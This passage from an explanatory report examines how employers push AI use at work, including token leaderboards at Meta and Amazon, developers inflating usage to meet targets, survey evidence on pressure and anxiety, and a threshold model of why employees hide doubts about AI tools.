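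Compliance with disclosure rules is hard to judge because nobody knows how many contributions involve AI. *Perspective on AI and quantum open-source software* (2026) counted disclosures in 19 scientific projects. The median quantum computing project disclosed AI use in 0.43% of this year's pull requests, compared with 4.56% in the median mainstream project. All eight mainstream projects asked for disclosure, but only three of the eleven quantum ones did, so contributors may disclose more when asked. The two communities may also differ in how much AI they use.

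Whether AI use is disclosed may depend as much on the tool as on the developer's candour. *The AI Attribution Paradox* (2025) examined 14,300 commits, 95% of which mentioned an AI tool, and found that only 30% clearly credited AI with writing code. The share was about 80% for Claude users and 9% for Copilot users. Some coding agents add a credit line automatically, so a developer may disclose AI use just by keeping a default setting. A few individuals can also distort the totals. In one of the 19 scientific projects, half of this year's commits carried a disclosure, but a single maintainer wrote 1,107 of those 1,145 commits.

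## What happens when employers require AI use?

Workers who expect colleagues to think less of them for using AI have a reason to hide it, but a mandate encourages them to show that they use it, whether or not it helps their work. Some mandates are just a memo. Others come with a measure of each employee's AI use, which managers may consider when deciding whom to promote.

### Memos from the top

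In 2025 Tobias Lütke, chief executive of the e-commerce software company Shopify, told staff that using AI was "a baseline expectation". Anyone who wanted more resources had to show first that AI could not do the work. The same year the language-learning company Duolingo said it would be "AI-first". It would evaluate employees on their AI use, replace contractors with AI, and add staff only where a team could not automate the work.

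Both chief executives have since had second thoughts, as Osmonbekov (2026) recounts in *Shopify CEO says employees’ ‘slop grenades’ are making more work*. In September 2026 Lütke complained that employees were sending one another unchecked AI-written emails and code, which the company calls "slop grenades". Duolingo's Luis von Ahn admitted in May that he had got carried away by how well AI wrote in demonstrations. He said that a fifth of a thousand stories for language learners might be "pure slop". He was expressing regret about the lessons, so it remains unclear whether judging staff on their AI use was also a mistake.

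Osmonbekov also cites a 2026 survey of 962 American desk workers by BetterUp Labs and Stanford's Social Media Lab. Of these, 53% admitted sending colleagues "workslop", polished AI output that needed rework. This was more common in organisations that encouraged AI use, perhaps just because people there use AI more. Only 38% reported receiving any workslop, which is odd because every piece sent reaches at least one colleague. Some recipients may not have recognised it, because it looks finished.

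### Counting tokens

To see who has complied with an AI requirement, some companies measure employees' AI use, usually in tokens. A token is a piece of text about three quarters of a word long that an AI system reads or writes. O'Brien (2026) reports in *A flex in corporate America, AI ‘tokenmaxxing’ fades* that in the spring of 2026 Silicon Valley executives promoted "tokenmaxxing", or using as many tokens as possible, as the mark of a strong employee.

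At Meta, an employee built a leaderboard called "Claudeonomics" that ranked the company's roughly 85,000 workers by tokens consumed. Roytburg (2026), in *‘That doesn’t sound very healthy’*, puts the total at more than 60 trillion in 30 days. That is about 700 million tokens per person, or some 530 million words. Nobody reads or writes that much, but a coding agent calls its model again and again during a task and may process the same files each time. A huge total is therefore not proof of waste, though it isn't proof of work either. Meta reportedly stopped the leaderboard in April after press reports about it, according to heise's *Too much tokenmaxxing?*

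The leaderboard was a staff project. However, Meta itself counted lines of AI-generated code as a performance metric for engineers, according to a Harvard Business Review article excerpted in beSpacific's *When Using AI Leads to “Brain Fry”* (2026). Landymore (2026) adds in *CEOs Now Being Forced to Reverse Course, Cut AI Spending* that Meta factored AI use into performance reviews.

An employer can also require AI use without announcing it, by setting deadlines and workloads that engineers can't meet without AI. TechSpot's *Like an assembly line* retells a New York Times report in which Amazon engineers described shorter deadlines and teams that were cut in half but still had to produce as much code. One engineer said a website feature that used to take a few weeks often had to be ready within days.

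### Amazon's leaderboard

Amazon's case is the best documented, because reporters described what staff did and the company later published its own view of the metrics. Amazon wanted more than 80% of its developers to use AI every week. A leaderboard called KiroRank, named after the company's coding tool Kiro, scored staff on their activity, and staff could earn badges.

In May 2026 the Financial Times reported that some Amazon employees were having AI agents perform unnecessary tasks to consume more tokens, a story also carried in Ars Technica's *Amazon employees are "tokenmaxxing" due to pressure to use AI tools* (2026). The report relied on a few unnamed employees, who were mostly describing colleagues, so nobody outside Amazon knows how widespread the practice was. Amazon's reaction suggests that it was common enough to concern the company. Amazon closed the leaderboard on 29 May, and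 Dave Treadwell, a senior vice president, asked staff not to "use AI just for the sake of using AI", according to the Miami Herald's *Amazon joins Microsoft in sending AI message to employees*.

Amazon had told employees that token counts would not affect their performance reviews, but several told the Financial Times that they thought managers were watching the counts anyway. They had reason to doubt the company. Fortune (2026) reported that it had laid off about 30,000 corporate workers between October 2025 and January 2026. Its chief executive, Andy Jassy, had also written that AI would reduce the number of employees it needed. One worker told Big Technology that they would end up in Amazon's performance management system for failing to keep up if their teammates used AI for documents and they didn't. More than 1,000 employees have signed Amazon Employees for Climate Justice's *AI Open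 Letter*, which asks for a more responsible rollout.

Accounts differ on why Amazon closed the leaderboard. A spokesperson called it an informal tracker made by a group of employees. An internal announcement said it had achieved its goal of encouraging adoption, while several employees believed it closed because it was easy to game, according to Tech Newsday's *Amazon shuts down internal AI leaderboard* (2026). Amazon had also begun to examine AI-assisted changes more closely after outages on its retail site in March, so engineers had to use more AI and expect stricter checks when they did.

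In October, Amazon set out its position in a memo to engineers, which Terkowitz (2026) introduced in *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer*. The company called metrics such as token use and tool adoption "deeply flawed" and warned that treating them as targets could raise costs. It said that engineers whose work doesn't benefit from AI should document why and take this to their manager, and that this would count as "a finding, not a failing". But it also described the metrics as appropriate for engineers to use when thinking about their careers. Tilo (2026) points out in *Amazon admits AI metrics are flawed but says they still count* that the memo doesn't mention whether the metrics feature in formal reviews or promotions.

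Amazon defends the metrics by saying they have correlated well with results, with the teams that embraced AI most delivering more and the others falling behind. Some of that correlation could arise because teams whose tasks suit AI both use it more and deliver more. Telling a different team to use more tokens would not give it those tasks. The memo partly allows for this. According to *Amazon warns against tokenmaxxing* (Osmonbekov, 2026), it advises managers to ask why the lowest tenth of users use AI so little, and to check whether the heaviest tenth are delivering more. That is a sensible way to treat a poor measure, as long as the engineers who use AI least believe their managers only want to understand why.

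### How a usage target defeats itself

Performative use can spread without anyone lying. Suppose ten developers at Dorota's company have a coding agent. Five build new web pages, which suits the agent, and each uses 40 million tokens and ships 12 changes a month. Dorota and the other four maintain an old settlement system that the agent often misreads, and each uses 10 million tokens and ships eight changes a month.

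The director notices that the heavy users ship 50% more and sets everyone a target of 40 million tokens. Dorota's group meets it in the cheapest way available, by having the agent rewrite comments and summarise documents that nobody will open. They still ship eight changes each. If a million tokens cost $5, the company's month looks like this:

| | Before the target | After the target |
|---|---|---|
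| Tokens used by Dorota's group | 50 million | 200 million |
| Tokens used by the web group | 200 million | 200 million |
| Changes shipped by both groups | 100 | 100 |
| Cost of tokens | $1,250 | $2,000 |
| Token cost per change | $12.50 | $20.00 |

The director sees AI use rise by 60% and takes this as proof that the agent is worth having, because heavy users used to ship more changes. If that pattern had held, the company would now ship 120 changes a month. It ships 100, and each uses 60% more tokens. The director also can no longer tell from low token counts where the agent isn't helping, because all ten developers' counts now look the same.

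Roytburg connects this to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being good once it becomes a target. Better measures help, but people can still game them. Amazon moved from raw token counts to "normalised deployments", which track whether engineers regularly use AI to write useful code. Dorota's summaries would not count under this measure, but she could submit the rewritten comments as a change, or split one change into two.

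The fashion for counting tokens seems to have ended because of cost more than embarrassment. Uber had used up its annual budget for some AI coding tools by April 2026, and its chief operating officer, Andrew Macdonald, found no clear relationship between AI spending and successful products. The company then capped spending at $1,500 per employee per month. AT&T, Meta and Walmart have also limited staff use, according to The Next Web's *The tokenmaxxing era is over. Now companies are ‘tokenminimizing’* (2026). A cap gives developers a reason to save the agent for tasks where it helps, which is roughly what employers wanted, but it can also stop someone who would have used the extra tokens well.

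Most companies have never faced bills on this scale. DX's *State of AI Impact in Engineering* (2026) covers more than 500 organisations that use the company's measurement software. The median organisation spent about $44,000 on AI in the second quarter of 2026, up from $1,500 three quarters earlier but still a small bill for a company with hundreds of engineers. The stories about leaderboards and runaway budgets come mostly from a few very large technology firms. Roytburg notes that Amazon, Microsoft and Meta are also heavily invested in the technology they urge their employees to use.

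### What developers report

The best-known figures on pressure come from Adaptavist, a software consultancy, which surveyed 1,000 developers in the UK, the US, Germany, Spain and the Netherlands. Sugue (2026), in *Developers say AI use is driven by management pressure*, gives the main results:

| What developers reported | Share |
|---|---|
| AI use is becoming a formal performance metric | 58% |
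| They use AI more often than necessary to meet their organisation's expectations | 52% |
| Their employer judges them on how much they use AI, not on the quality of their work | 47% |
| They worry that they could lose their job if they don't use AI | 37% |

The press made these results sound worse than they are. The 52% would include a developer who uses an agent all day for good reasons and once a week to please a director, but Sugue's article begins by suggesting that half of developers use AI *mainly* to show management that they are adopting it. The 37% who fear for their jobs are a large minority, but Cawley's article of the same month describes a majority. The phrase "becoming a formal performance metric" is also imprecise, since a developer could agree with it because of a rumour or something they had read about Meta.

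Sugue's account doesn't explain how Adaptavist found its respondents, and some answers suggest that they were unusually hostile to AI or that the questions invited strong language. A third said they would rid the world of AI, while only about 6% of developers in the State of Devs survey chose the most negative of nine positions. It is easy to say in a questionnaire that you would get rid of AI, but the gap is still large.

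The survey suggests that compulsion makes people more anxious. Among developers who said AI use was being forced on them, 61% reported more anxiety about their long-term careers, compared with 54% of the whole sample. The difference between forced and unforced developers is larger than this, because the whole sample includes those who felt forced. If they made up half of it, the figure for the other half would be 47%. Anxious people may also be quicker to feel forced, which could explain part of the gap. Woollacott (2026), in *‘Organizations need to help developers grow alongside the technology’*, adds that three in ten said AI was already harming their career progression.

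Adaptavist is a consultancy that earns money by fixing management problems, and it tends to find them. Its DevOps lead, Matt Saunders, concluded that organisations should stop measuring adoption and give developers time, autonomy and support. Four months earlier, the Adaptavist Group's *83% of developers are vibe coding* (2026) reported that 87% of the 240 developers surveyed said generating code with AI saved them time, and it called for better governance. The two surveys are compatible, since a developer can save time with AI and still use more of it than the work needs.

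DX's data show no collapse in morale. The median share of developers who called themselves highly energised by their work stayed between 63% and 65% from the third quarter of 2025 to the second quarter of 2026. DX collects these answers through software that the developers' employers pay for, which may encourage more positive answers. Actual morale is probably somewhere between DX's results and those of surveys that make headlines about employers.

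Employers also seem to require AI use far less often outside software, since few AI users in the Ipsos survey gave an employer's requirement as their main reason for using it.

### Less bluffing, or a different kind

Workers may be pretending less about AI, according to a survey by WalkMe, which sells AI software to large companies. In August 2026, 28.3% of the 2,037 working Americans surveyed admitted they had ever pretended to know AI in a meeting, down from 45.2% in 2025. The share who admitted passing off AI-generated work as their own fell from 48.7% to 32.5%, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Workers are lying less about AI*.

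In a survey of 1,000 American workers by the workforce analytics firm Visier, 48% admitted exaggerating their AI use or skill to colleagues or leaders. *Faking it* (McEachran, 2026) quotes Visier's head of research as saying that people are more likely to exaggerate when their employer requires AI use, or when they feel that managers judge them on how they engage with AI.

These results conflict less than they seem to. WalkMe asked only about knowledge, and only in meetings, while Visier asked about both use and expertise, in front of anyone, so more people had something to admit. The fall in WalkMe's figures is too large to be sampling noise. A different mix of respondents could account for some of it, but an obvious explanation is that more people now know how to use AI and don't need to pretend.

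WalkMe's chief executive, Dan Adika, is less optimistic and thinks overconfidence has replaced the lying. In the survey, 90% of workers felt confident using AI, but only 24.6% said it worked on the first try, and half had at some point spent longer getting AI to do a task than doing it by hand would have taken. This is weak evidence of overconfidence, because experienced users expect to correct a first draft, and most people who have learned a spreadsheet program have at some point wasted hours on it.

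WalkMe's survey did not ask about running AI tools for no reason, a behaviour that employers created by counting tokens. A worker can pretend to know the tools in a meeting by nodding along, but has to use them to show up on a usage dashboard. As employers moved from asking about AI use to logging it, some workers may have moved from the first kind of pretence to the second. No survey has measured both kinds over time, so this is a guess. If it is right, WalkMe's decline and Adaptavist's 52% could both be accurate.

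### The managers' case

One of the main arguments managers make for requiring AI use is that people underrate tools they haven't tried. Gil Luria, an analyst at the brokerage D.A. Davidson, thought Amazon's incentives were unhealthy but conceded to Roytburg that most people won't change how they work unless somebody gives them a reason to.

Microsoft engineers whose manager used a command-line AI agent were much more likely to try it, but only a little more likely to keep using it. Most developers have now tried AI coding tools. In a late 2025 report on 85,350 developers at 435 companies, DX counted 90.2% as users of these tools and 1.5% as non-users, with no data on the rest. DX's customers are companies that invest in measuring productivity, so the true share of non-users is probably higher, as it was in Stack Overflow's April poll. Even so, a mandate meant to get developers to try AI would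 now affect few of them.

Usage targets usually aim to get existing users to use AI more. In the same DX report, daily users said they saved 4.1 hours a week and weekly users 3.5. If that difference came entirely from using AI more often, turning a weekly user into a daily one would save another 36 minutes a week. The actual gain would probably be smaller, because people who choose to use AI every day tend to have work that suits it. DX also found that adoption rose sharply over six months while the time saved per developer stayed near four hours a week.

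Newer figures give the managers more support. By the second quarter of 2026, heavy users in DX's data reported saving close to six hours or more. Better tools may make frequent use more worthwhile, but developers are estimating their own savings, and Atlassian's surveys showed that such estimates can vary widely from year to year.

Executives often point to exceptional people instead. Meta's chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, said that his best engineer spent the equivalent of his own salary on tokens and became five to ten times more productive as a result. That would be an excellent bargain, since output only has to double to cover a doubling in what an engineer costs. But this engineer was presumably good before the tokens, and a company that sets the same budget for everyone will get the average engineer's return on it. Macdonald's failure to find a clear link at Uber is a better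 guide to what a mandate would achieve, because it concerns a whole company.

The second argument for requiring AI use is that shared practices only work if everyone on a team follows them. Among DX's customers, AI wrote 52% of code in the second quarter of 2026, up from 24% two quarters earlier. Developers who never prompt an agent still have to review and maintain code that one wrote, so a team needs common rules for testing that code and stating where it came from. This is a strong reason to require everyone to learn how to check AI's work, but it doesn't show that everyone must generate code with it. Engineering leaders in Atlassian's 2026 survey reported spending more time managing and correcting AI output than developers did, according to InfoQ.

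A third argument for mandates, which managers seldom make, is that they might protect people from the social evaluation penalty, because using AI is no longer a sign of weakness when everyone has to do it. The Microsoft experiment, which detected no such penalty, fits this idea. A quota could undo this benefit by leading people to suspect that a colleague with a very high token count is using AI for show.

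### Training without a mandate

The job-search company Indeed never ordered anyone to use AI, Michael Redding of Indeed told DX. It designed a self-paced course for its engineers, worked with engineering leaders to encourage them to finish it, and set up places where they could discuss what they had learned. It set a suggested target for completing the training, expecting that people who tried the tools and liked them would keep using them. Adoption rose from 25% to 97%.

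The result is less conclusive than it sounds. Adoption passed 90% across DX's customers in early 2026, so many of Indeed's engineers might have started using AI anyway, and engineers whose leaders encourage them to finish a course are under some pressure too. An adoption rate also doesn't show how often people use a tool. Kapani (2026), in *You bought the AI tool. Are your engineers using it?*, reports that Claude Code, the most widely adopted coding tool, had 78% adoption but only 50% daily use. DX sells the software that employers use to measure these rates, so it has reason to publicise a customer's success.

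Indeed didn't require its engineers to use AI, so they had less reason to run the tools for show. Its 97% figure is therefore better evidence that they found the tools useful than the same figure would be at a company with a leaderboard.

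## Why do some people keep their doubts about AI to themselves?

An employer that logs AI use can see who runs the tools, but it learns who thinks they are a mistake only if people say so, and saying so may hurt them. Dorota called the coding agent a great help at the staff meeting, though she privately thought it wrote clumsy code. If honesty would have hurt her a good deal and changed nothing, praising the agent was sensible.

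### What speaking costs and what it can achieve

The most serious risk of voicing doubts is to a person's career. Writer, which sells AI software to large businesses, and the research firm Workplace Intelligence surveyed 1,200 senior executives and 1,200 employees. According to Writer's *Enterprise AI adoption in 2026* (2026), 60% of the executives planned to lay off people who couldn't or wouldn't adopt AI, and 77% said refusing to become proficient in it would rule an employee out of promotion. The executives may never act on these plans, and Writer benefits if companies believe everyone else is this strict. The plans also concern people who don't adopt AI, and Dorota uses it every day. But a director who hears her call the agent clumsy may not make that distinction.

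Even people whose jobs are safe may hide their doubts about AI to avoid looking behind the times. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, thinks that not every team at the company has "got the memo" on AI, according to *Microsoft's 11-developer Cowork team is CEO Satya Nadella's template* (Arshad, 2026). After a remark like that, an engineer who has tested a tool for months and found it poor is hard to tell apart from one who never opened it. Employees had similar worries before generative AI. Frances Milliken, Elizabeth Morrison and Patricia Hewlin interviewed 40 employees for a 2003 study, and the reason people gave most often for keeping things from their bosses was fear of a negative label.

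Voicing doubts can also cause friction with a manager. If Dorota's manager chose the agent, or promised the director results from it, criticism of the agent is also criticism of the manager. This friction is less serious than losing a promotion, but she would face it at every weekly meeting.

A developer who voices her doubts about AI might change a decision or discover that a colleague agrees with her. She would also stop pretending, which some people value a lot. Her influence depends on the question. Her opinion could settle which of two coding agents her team tries next, but it is very unlikely to overturn a company-wide mandate. People may therefore speak frankly about a particular tool but not about the policy that makes them use it.

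### How six doubters can all speak, or none

Much of the cost falls on whoever speaks first. Suppose that speaking is worth *V* to a person, that speaking alone would cost them *C*, and that everyone who speaks shares the cost equally. Once *n* others have spoken, the person will join them if

*V* ≥ *C* / (*n* + 1)

For Dorota, the harm from speaking alone is four times the benefit of speaking, so she speaks once three others have, which makes her threshold three. The equation is a simplification, but Timur Kuran's explanation of sudden revolutions depends on the same idea, that people differ in how much open opposition they need to see before they join it.

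Dorota's team has ten engineers, and six of them doubt the agent. One will say so even if nobody else has. The other five need one, two, three, four and five people, respectively, to speak before they will. Once the first engineer speaks, the others follow one by one until all six have spoken, and the director learns that most of the team has doubts.

Now suppose the first engineer has just taken out a mortgage and would prefer not to speak first. Their threshold rises from zero to one. Two engineers are now waiting for one person to speak, and the other four wait as well. Nobody speaks, even though all six hold the same opinions as before.

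| Thresholds of the six doubters | How many speak | What the director sees |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 6 | A majority with doubts |
| 1, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 0 | A contented team |
| 0, 1, 3, 3, 4, 5 | 2 | Two complainers |

The third row may be the most misleading, because the director has heard some criticism and will probably conclude there is no more.

A small change can silence a whole team or get it talking. If a rumour of layoffs made speaking alone 10% riskier for everyone in the first row, each threshold would rise by one, and nobody would go first. If a new colleague who speaks her mind joined the silent team in the second row, the two engineers with a threshold of one would speak up after her, and then the other four would too.

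The example ignores that a criticism from the most respected engineer probably counts for more than one from a trainee, and that the four who like the agent may argue back. The model's main weakness is that nobody can observe a threshold. One can always attribute a team's silence to thresholds that were too high, so the model is more useful for explaining how silence could hide doubt than for showing that it does.

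### The spiral of silence

Elisabeth Noelle-Neumann, a German pollster and political scientist, proposed a related theory in 1974. In her account, people fear isolation, so they constantly try to sense which opinions are common and which are gaining ground. Those who think their view is losing ground go quiet. This makes the view seem rarer than it is, so more of the people who hold it go quiet too. She called this process a spiral of silence.

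Both theories explain how a common view can disappear from conversation, but they differ on what keeps people quiet. For Noelle-Neumann, people fear isolation, so their silence depends on what they believe the majority thinks. Kuran counts any social penalty, including punishment by someone powerful, and in his model people often go beyond silence and praise what they dislike, as Dorota did.

The difference would show if the director published an anonymous poll in which six of the ten engineers doubted the agent. By Noelle-Neumann's reasoning, the doubters should find it easier to talk once they learned they were the majority. But if Dorota is afraid for her promotion, the poll changes little, because the director still decides who is promoted and nobody has yet spoken up. She might go on waiting for three colleagues to speak.

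Research on the spiral of silence, the idea that people keep quiet when they think others disagree with them, has found only a weak effect. In 2018 Jörg Matthes, Johannes Knoll and Christian von Sikorski combined 66 studies and found a correlation of about 0.1 between thinking that others share one's opinion and being willing to voice it, which accounts for about 1% of the variation in people's willingness to speak. But most of this research concerns political opinions, which rarely affect people's pay.

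### What workers say about speaking up

There is little direct evidence that workers are afraid to voice doubts about AI. The closest figure comes from the Writer survey, reported in HRreview's *Employees ‘stay silent’ over harmful AI errors at work*. Three in ten employees did not feel safe reporting harmful or unethical AI behaviour inside their company because they feared retaliation, while 90% of executives believed employees were comfortable raising concerns.

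These two figures conflict less than they seem to. If three in ten employees feel unsafe, up to seven in ten may feel safe, so an executive who thinks staff are comfortable could be right about most of them. The figures also don't show that anybody stayed silent. HRreview also reports that 28% of employees had seen AI produce something dangerously wrong, unethical or biased, but they could be entirely different people from those who felt unsafe reporting such output.

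The survey is also a poor guide to software work, because Writer questioned only non-technical employees who already used AI. They worked in six departments, including human resources, finance, legal, marketing and sales, according to Writer's *AI adoption in the enterprise* (2026). Half were managers, who may find it easier to speak up than the people below them. The respondents came from five countries, although HRreview describes them as British. The fieldwork ended on 25 January 2026 (Workplace Intelligence, *Case Study*), so the answers are almost a year old.

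Reporting a harmful error is also different from doubting a tool. Many employers require staff to report errors, and a worker can do so while being enthusiastic about AI. Workers who think the agent makes the team's code worse have no such protection, so more than three in ten may be afraid to say so. The share may also be smaller, because the stakes are lower than in an accusation of harm.

Developers have complaints about AI that they could raise. *Technostress in the Age of AI* (De Souza Santos, Santos and colleagues, 2026) analysed anonymous written answers from 121 software professionals in 26 countries. Fifty-five worried about whether a software career would remain viable, and 25 described new pressures from their organisations, such as faster delivery, more AI use or fewer staff. One wrote that their bosses now "think I can finish everything much faster" and gave them more work to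 do in less time. The questions asked about difficulties, which invites complaints, but 29 people described AI as an opportunity or no threat to their careers. The researchers did not ask whether anyone had told their boss, so the answers don't show whether developers keep these concerns to themselves.

Some workers who dislike a tool avoid it without saying so. Fortune (2026) reported in April on a WalkMe survey of 3,750 executives and employees in 14 countries, in which 54% had bypassed their company's AI tools in the past 30 days and done the work by hand. That would include anyone who once found it quicker to write an email themselves, so the figure is weak evidence of how many object to AI. But for those who do object, working by hand carries little risk if nobody checks the usage logs.

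A survey could fill this gap by asking developers whether they have kept a doubt about AI to themselves at work in the past six months, whom they kept it from, and why. Until someone runs one, the claim that fear keeps developers quiet is mostly an inference from what they could lose by speaking up.

### The job market behind the silence

Losing a job is worse when the next one is hard to find. In Devographics' State of Devs survey, nearly one in ten developers had been laid off in the nine months before answering, and a quarter had been laid off at some point in their career. Almost half (2,578 of 5,352) had experienced job insecurity.

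The survey also asked people how likely they were to have to change careers within five years for reasons beyond their control. Of the 5,334 who answered, 26% thought it somewhat or very likely and 50% thought it unlikely. The question doesn't mention AI, so some may have been thinking of their health or a work visa.

Layoffs may have become more common since the previous year. Comeau (2025), a web developer who writes about the trade, discussed what appears to be the 2025 edition of the same survey, in which 8% had been laid off in the past year. The newer figure of nearly 10% in nine months would be about 12% in a year, which is 50% higher. But neither sample is representative, and people who have just lost a job have more time and more reason to answer a survey about careers.

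Engineers are increasingly worried about job security even though layoff rates are fairly stable, according to LeadDev's *The engineering leadership report 2026* (2026), which draws on 600 engineering leaders. Channel Dive reports that Oracle cut 21,000 employees, citing AI, and that Meta cut 8,000, with managers and software engineers the most affected. Yet software engineers and developers make up 55% of hiring at the largest technology companies, up from 46% in 2019. That larger share could still mean fewer new engineering jobs if total hiring has fallen.

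Only 3% to 4% of American workers tell Gallup that technology is very likely to eliminate their job within five years. In State of Devs, 8% of developers thought it very likely that they would be forced to change careers. Developers seem more anxious than workers in general, although the questions and samples differ too much for an exact comparison.

Whether people speak up depends more on what they fear than on the true rate of layoffs. If the news from Oracle and Meta doubled what Dorota expected to lose by speaking alone, her threshold for speaking would rise from three colleagues to seven, and she would never speak because only five share her doubts. Gallup also found that using AI raised anxiety about losing one's job except where employees had well-structured management, so some employers can probably make it less risky to voice doubts without changing the job market.

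### Who speaks in public

People in senior positions are more likely to feel that their jobs are safe, though most still do not. In a global survey by the payroll company ADP, 18% of individual contributors felt their job was safe, compared with 23% of middle managers, 31% of upper managers and 35% of top executives (Fortune, 2026).

Senior people have also used their positions to speak out. In July 2026 about a thousand employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies signed a letter about regulating AI (Washenko, *AI company employees petition US government for regulation*, 2026). The supporters included vice presidents at Meta and Google (WFTV, *Tech industry workers urge U.S. government to slow pace of A.I. development*, 2026). Signing it was probably less risky than criticising an employer's own tools, because the letter asked the government to act and concerned the pace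 of the whole industry.

Some executives who tell their staff to use AI may be hiding doubts of their own. In Writer's survey, 75% of executives admitted that their company's AI strategy was "more for show" than real guidance, which they have presumably not told their staff. The survey also found that 64% of chief executives feared losing their job if they failed to lead the move to AI.

A good reputation also makes doubts less risky to voice, because it changes how listeners interpret them. When a developer with 20 years of good work says that the agent writes poor code, colleagues hear a professional judgment, but the same criticism from a trainee may sound like an admission that they can't use the agent. The Microsoft engineers rated identical code lower when they thought a junior had written it, so they might well take a junior's criticism less seriously too.

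Independent developers don't risk annoying a manager, and those who earn money from a blog or a course may gain readers by taking a strong position. So some of the most vocal public doubters, like some of the most vocal enthusiasts, are people who benefit from speaking out. Employees who read them learn little about what their own coworkers think.

Most employees lack these advantages, but they can speak out as a group. In 2019 more than 8,000 Amazon staff signed an open letter asking the company to cut its carbon emissions. The following January, members of the group behind the letter said that Amazon's human resources and legal staff had questioned them, and that some had received written warnings that they could be dismissed if they kept speaking out (Newcomb, 2020, *Amazon Is on a Collision Course With Employee Activists*). Later that month, more than 300 employees criticised the company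 under their own names and job titles, although company policy forbade it (Fortune, 2020). Dismissing that many people would be harder than dismissing two, because it would disrupt the business and make the news.

The same group, Amazon Employees for Climate Justice, published its letter about AI in November 2025. The letter had 1,039 signatures by one count, about an eighth as many as the climate letter. It listed the signers by job title and organisation, without their names. The signers complained that Amazon was forcing them to use AI while working to cut its workforce. They also asked for "ethical AI working groups" to give employees a say, according to LeadDev's *Amazon employees demand a voice in AI decisions amid layoff fears* (2025).

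Amazon had a workforce of 1.53 million (Fortune, 2025), so the signers made up about seven in every 10,000. The others were not necessarily content. Many of them work in warehouses and may never have seen the letter. Amazon had also recently announced 14,000 job cuts, which could explain why people withheld their names, but the letter also covered climate, surveillance and authoritarianism, and an engineer with doubts only about coding agents might not have wanted to sign it.

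Microsoft workers revealed even less about themselves when a group of current and former employees circulated a letter in November 2026 signed only "concerned Microsoft workers". Their central complaint was that "enforced adoption of AI tools is making our morale, work, and products worse" (Kerr, 2026, in *Joyless and demoralizing*). They said that the company pushed them to use AI for almost every part of their jobs, often with little training, and that they lost time correcting poor output and rolling back features. They asked Microsoft to involve employees in decisions about AI and to stop tying AI use to rewards or reprimands (Kanchwala, in *Working Here Is Joyless & Demoralising*).

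Anonymity protects the writers but weakens their statements, because readers can't tell how many "concerned Microsoft workers" there are or how many still work there. The Amazon signers' list of job titles is a compromise, since it shows that some of them know the work but doesn't identify anyone.

The letter gained attention because Microsoft had just offered buyouts to about 60,000 employees. Herrera (2026), in *Microsoft offers buyouts to nearly 30% of workforce in ongoing AI shift*, puts the offer in the context of job cuts and heavy spending on data centres. A buyout could quieten a company without threatening anybody. In 1970 the economist Albert Hirschman argued that when leaving is easy, the people who would complain most may be the first to go. In Dorota's team, the engineer with a threshold of zero might take the buyout, and the five remaining doubters would all wait for somebody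 else to speak first.

Some workers are organising to make it safer to voice doubts. US technology workers have been speaking out on AI and forming or joining unions, according to Mitbestimmungsportal's *US tech workers push back against AI and Big Tech*. What We Will's *Microsoft Workers Solidarity Call* (2026) invites employees to an online meeting on 7 December, with support circles for those deciding about a buyout. The programme names one speaker, Clarissa Redwine, but lists the Microsoft employees only as workers. One of them, who makes video games, will explain how a union improved job security.

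### Enthusiasts who keep quiet

The same calculation can silence people who like AI. Henrik, who looks down on AI, reviews everybody's code. If six of the ten engineers liked the agent, but each waited for a few others to say so before annoying him, all six could stay quiet. Henrik would then believe that the whole team shared his opinion.

In 19 interviews, Xia and colleagues found people who thought AI tools were useful but avoided mentioning them in some settings. A professor of digital business had experimented with generative AI for research and designed a course on it for doctoral students, but would not bring it up at a coffee morning because people would think "are you crazy?" A trainee solicitor avoided the subject with older colleagues, thinking it "best not to agitate them" with talk of a faster method.

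Doubters and enthusiasts usually fear different people. In a company that requires employees to use AI, doubters may have plenty of sympathetic colleagues but risk losing a promotion if they speak up, while enthusiasts have the director's support and risk only their colleagues' respect. Enthusiasm is riskier where peers hold the power, as in an open-source project whose maintainers reject AI-written code, or among freelancers who depend on recommendations from people who dislike AI. Developers were split about 50% to 39% in State of Devs, so someone joining a new team can't safely assume that colleagues hold either view.

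The same person can hide doubts from one colleague and enthusiasm from another. An engineer who thinks the agent is excellent for tests and bad for payment code might mention only the tests to the director and only the payment code to Henrik. Both would hear a sincere opinion but get the wrong idea of what the engineer thinks.

When people who like AI keep quiet, their team also loses its best evidence in favour of it. Henrik might listen to a colleague he respects who has found a good use for the agent. If such colleagues say nothing, he hears the case for AI only from a director who has bought it, and he has good reason to discount what the director says.

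The evidence here is as thin as the evidence on doubters. Xia and colleagues studied how people learn to use generative AI at work, not whether they voice their opinions of it, and some of the people they quote saw no need to discuss it. A larger study could ask both groups about the last view on AI they decided not to share.

### Silence without fear

Many people say nothing about AI because they don't find it worth discussing. A software engineer who used it extensively told Xia and colleagues that you wouldn't consult a colleague about every line you typed, and that AI was "at that level". A researcher looking for fear would see someone like this as silent.

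Others don't have a clear enough opinion to voice. In Henley Business School's *New survey finds AI acceptance on the rise*, 28% of workers gave "cautious" as their overriding feeling about AI at work, the most common answer. *How tech workers are feeling in 2026* (Segal and Rachitsky, 2026), which reports a July survey of technology workers, describes a group who are disoriented and tired but don't refuse to use AI. Cautious or tired people have little to announce at a staff meeting, though they might mention both the good and the bad if a colleague asked over lunch.

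People who don't use AI often have reasons other than doubts about it. *An Empirical Study of Generative AI Adoption in Software Engineering* (2025) surveyed 38 non-users in software work. About 23% gave a lack of skills or time as their reason, 21% had no need for the tools, and 19% thought the tools weren't good enough. Only the last group clearly had a criticism they might keep to themselves. With so few people, each figure could be off by more than ten percentage points.

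The belief that speaking up is useless may matter more than any of these. *Workers Grow More Uneasy About AI as Employer Support Declines*, in The National CIO Review, describes a study that found many American employees have less influence over technology at work than they want. Someone who expects to be ignored has little reason to speak, even when it is safe. In the equation, *V* is close to zero, so even a small drawback to speaking is enough to keep the person quiet.

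A company could run an experiment to learn whether engineers keep their doubts about AI tools to themselves out of fear or because they think speaking up is futile. One randomly chosen group of teams would get an anonymous channel for comments about the tools. Another group would sign their comments, but the head of engineering would promise to answer every one and publish what had changed as a result. If doubts appeared only in the anonymous channel, that would suggest fear. If the signed comments increased instead, people had probably stayed quiet because they thought nobody was listening. If both channels stayed empty, the engineers may have had little to say.

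## How do craft and professional identity shape reactions to AI?

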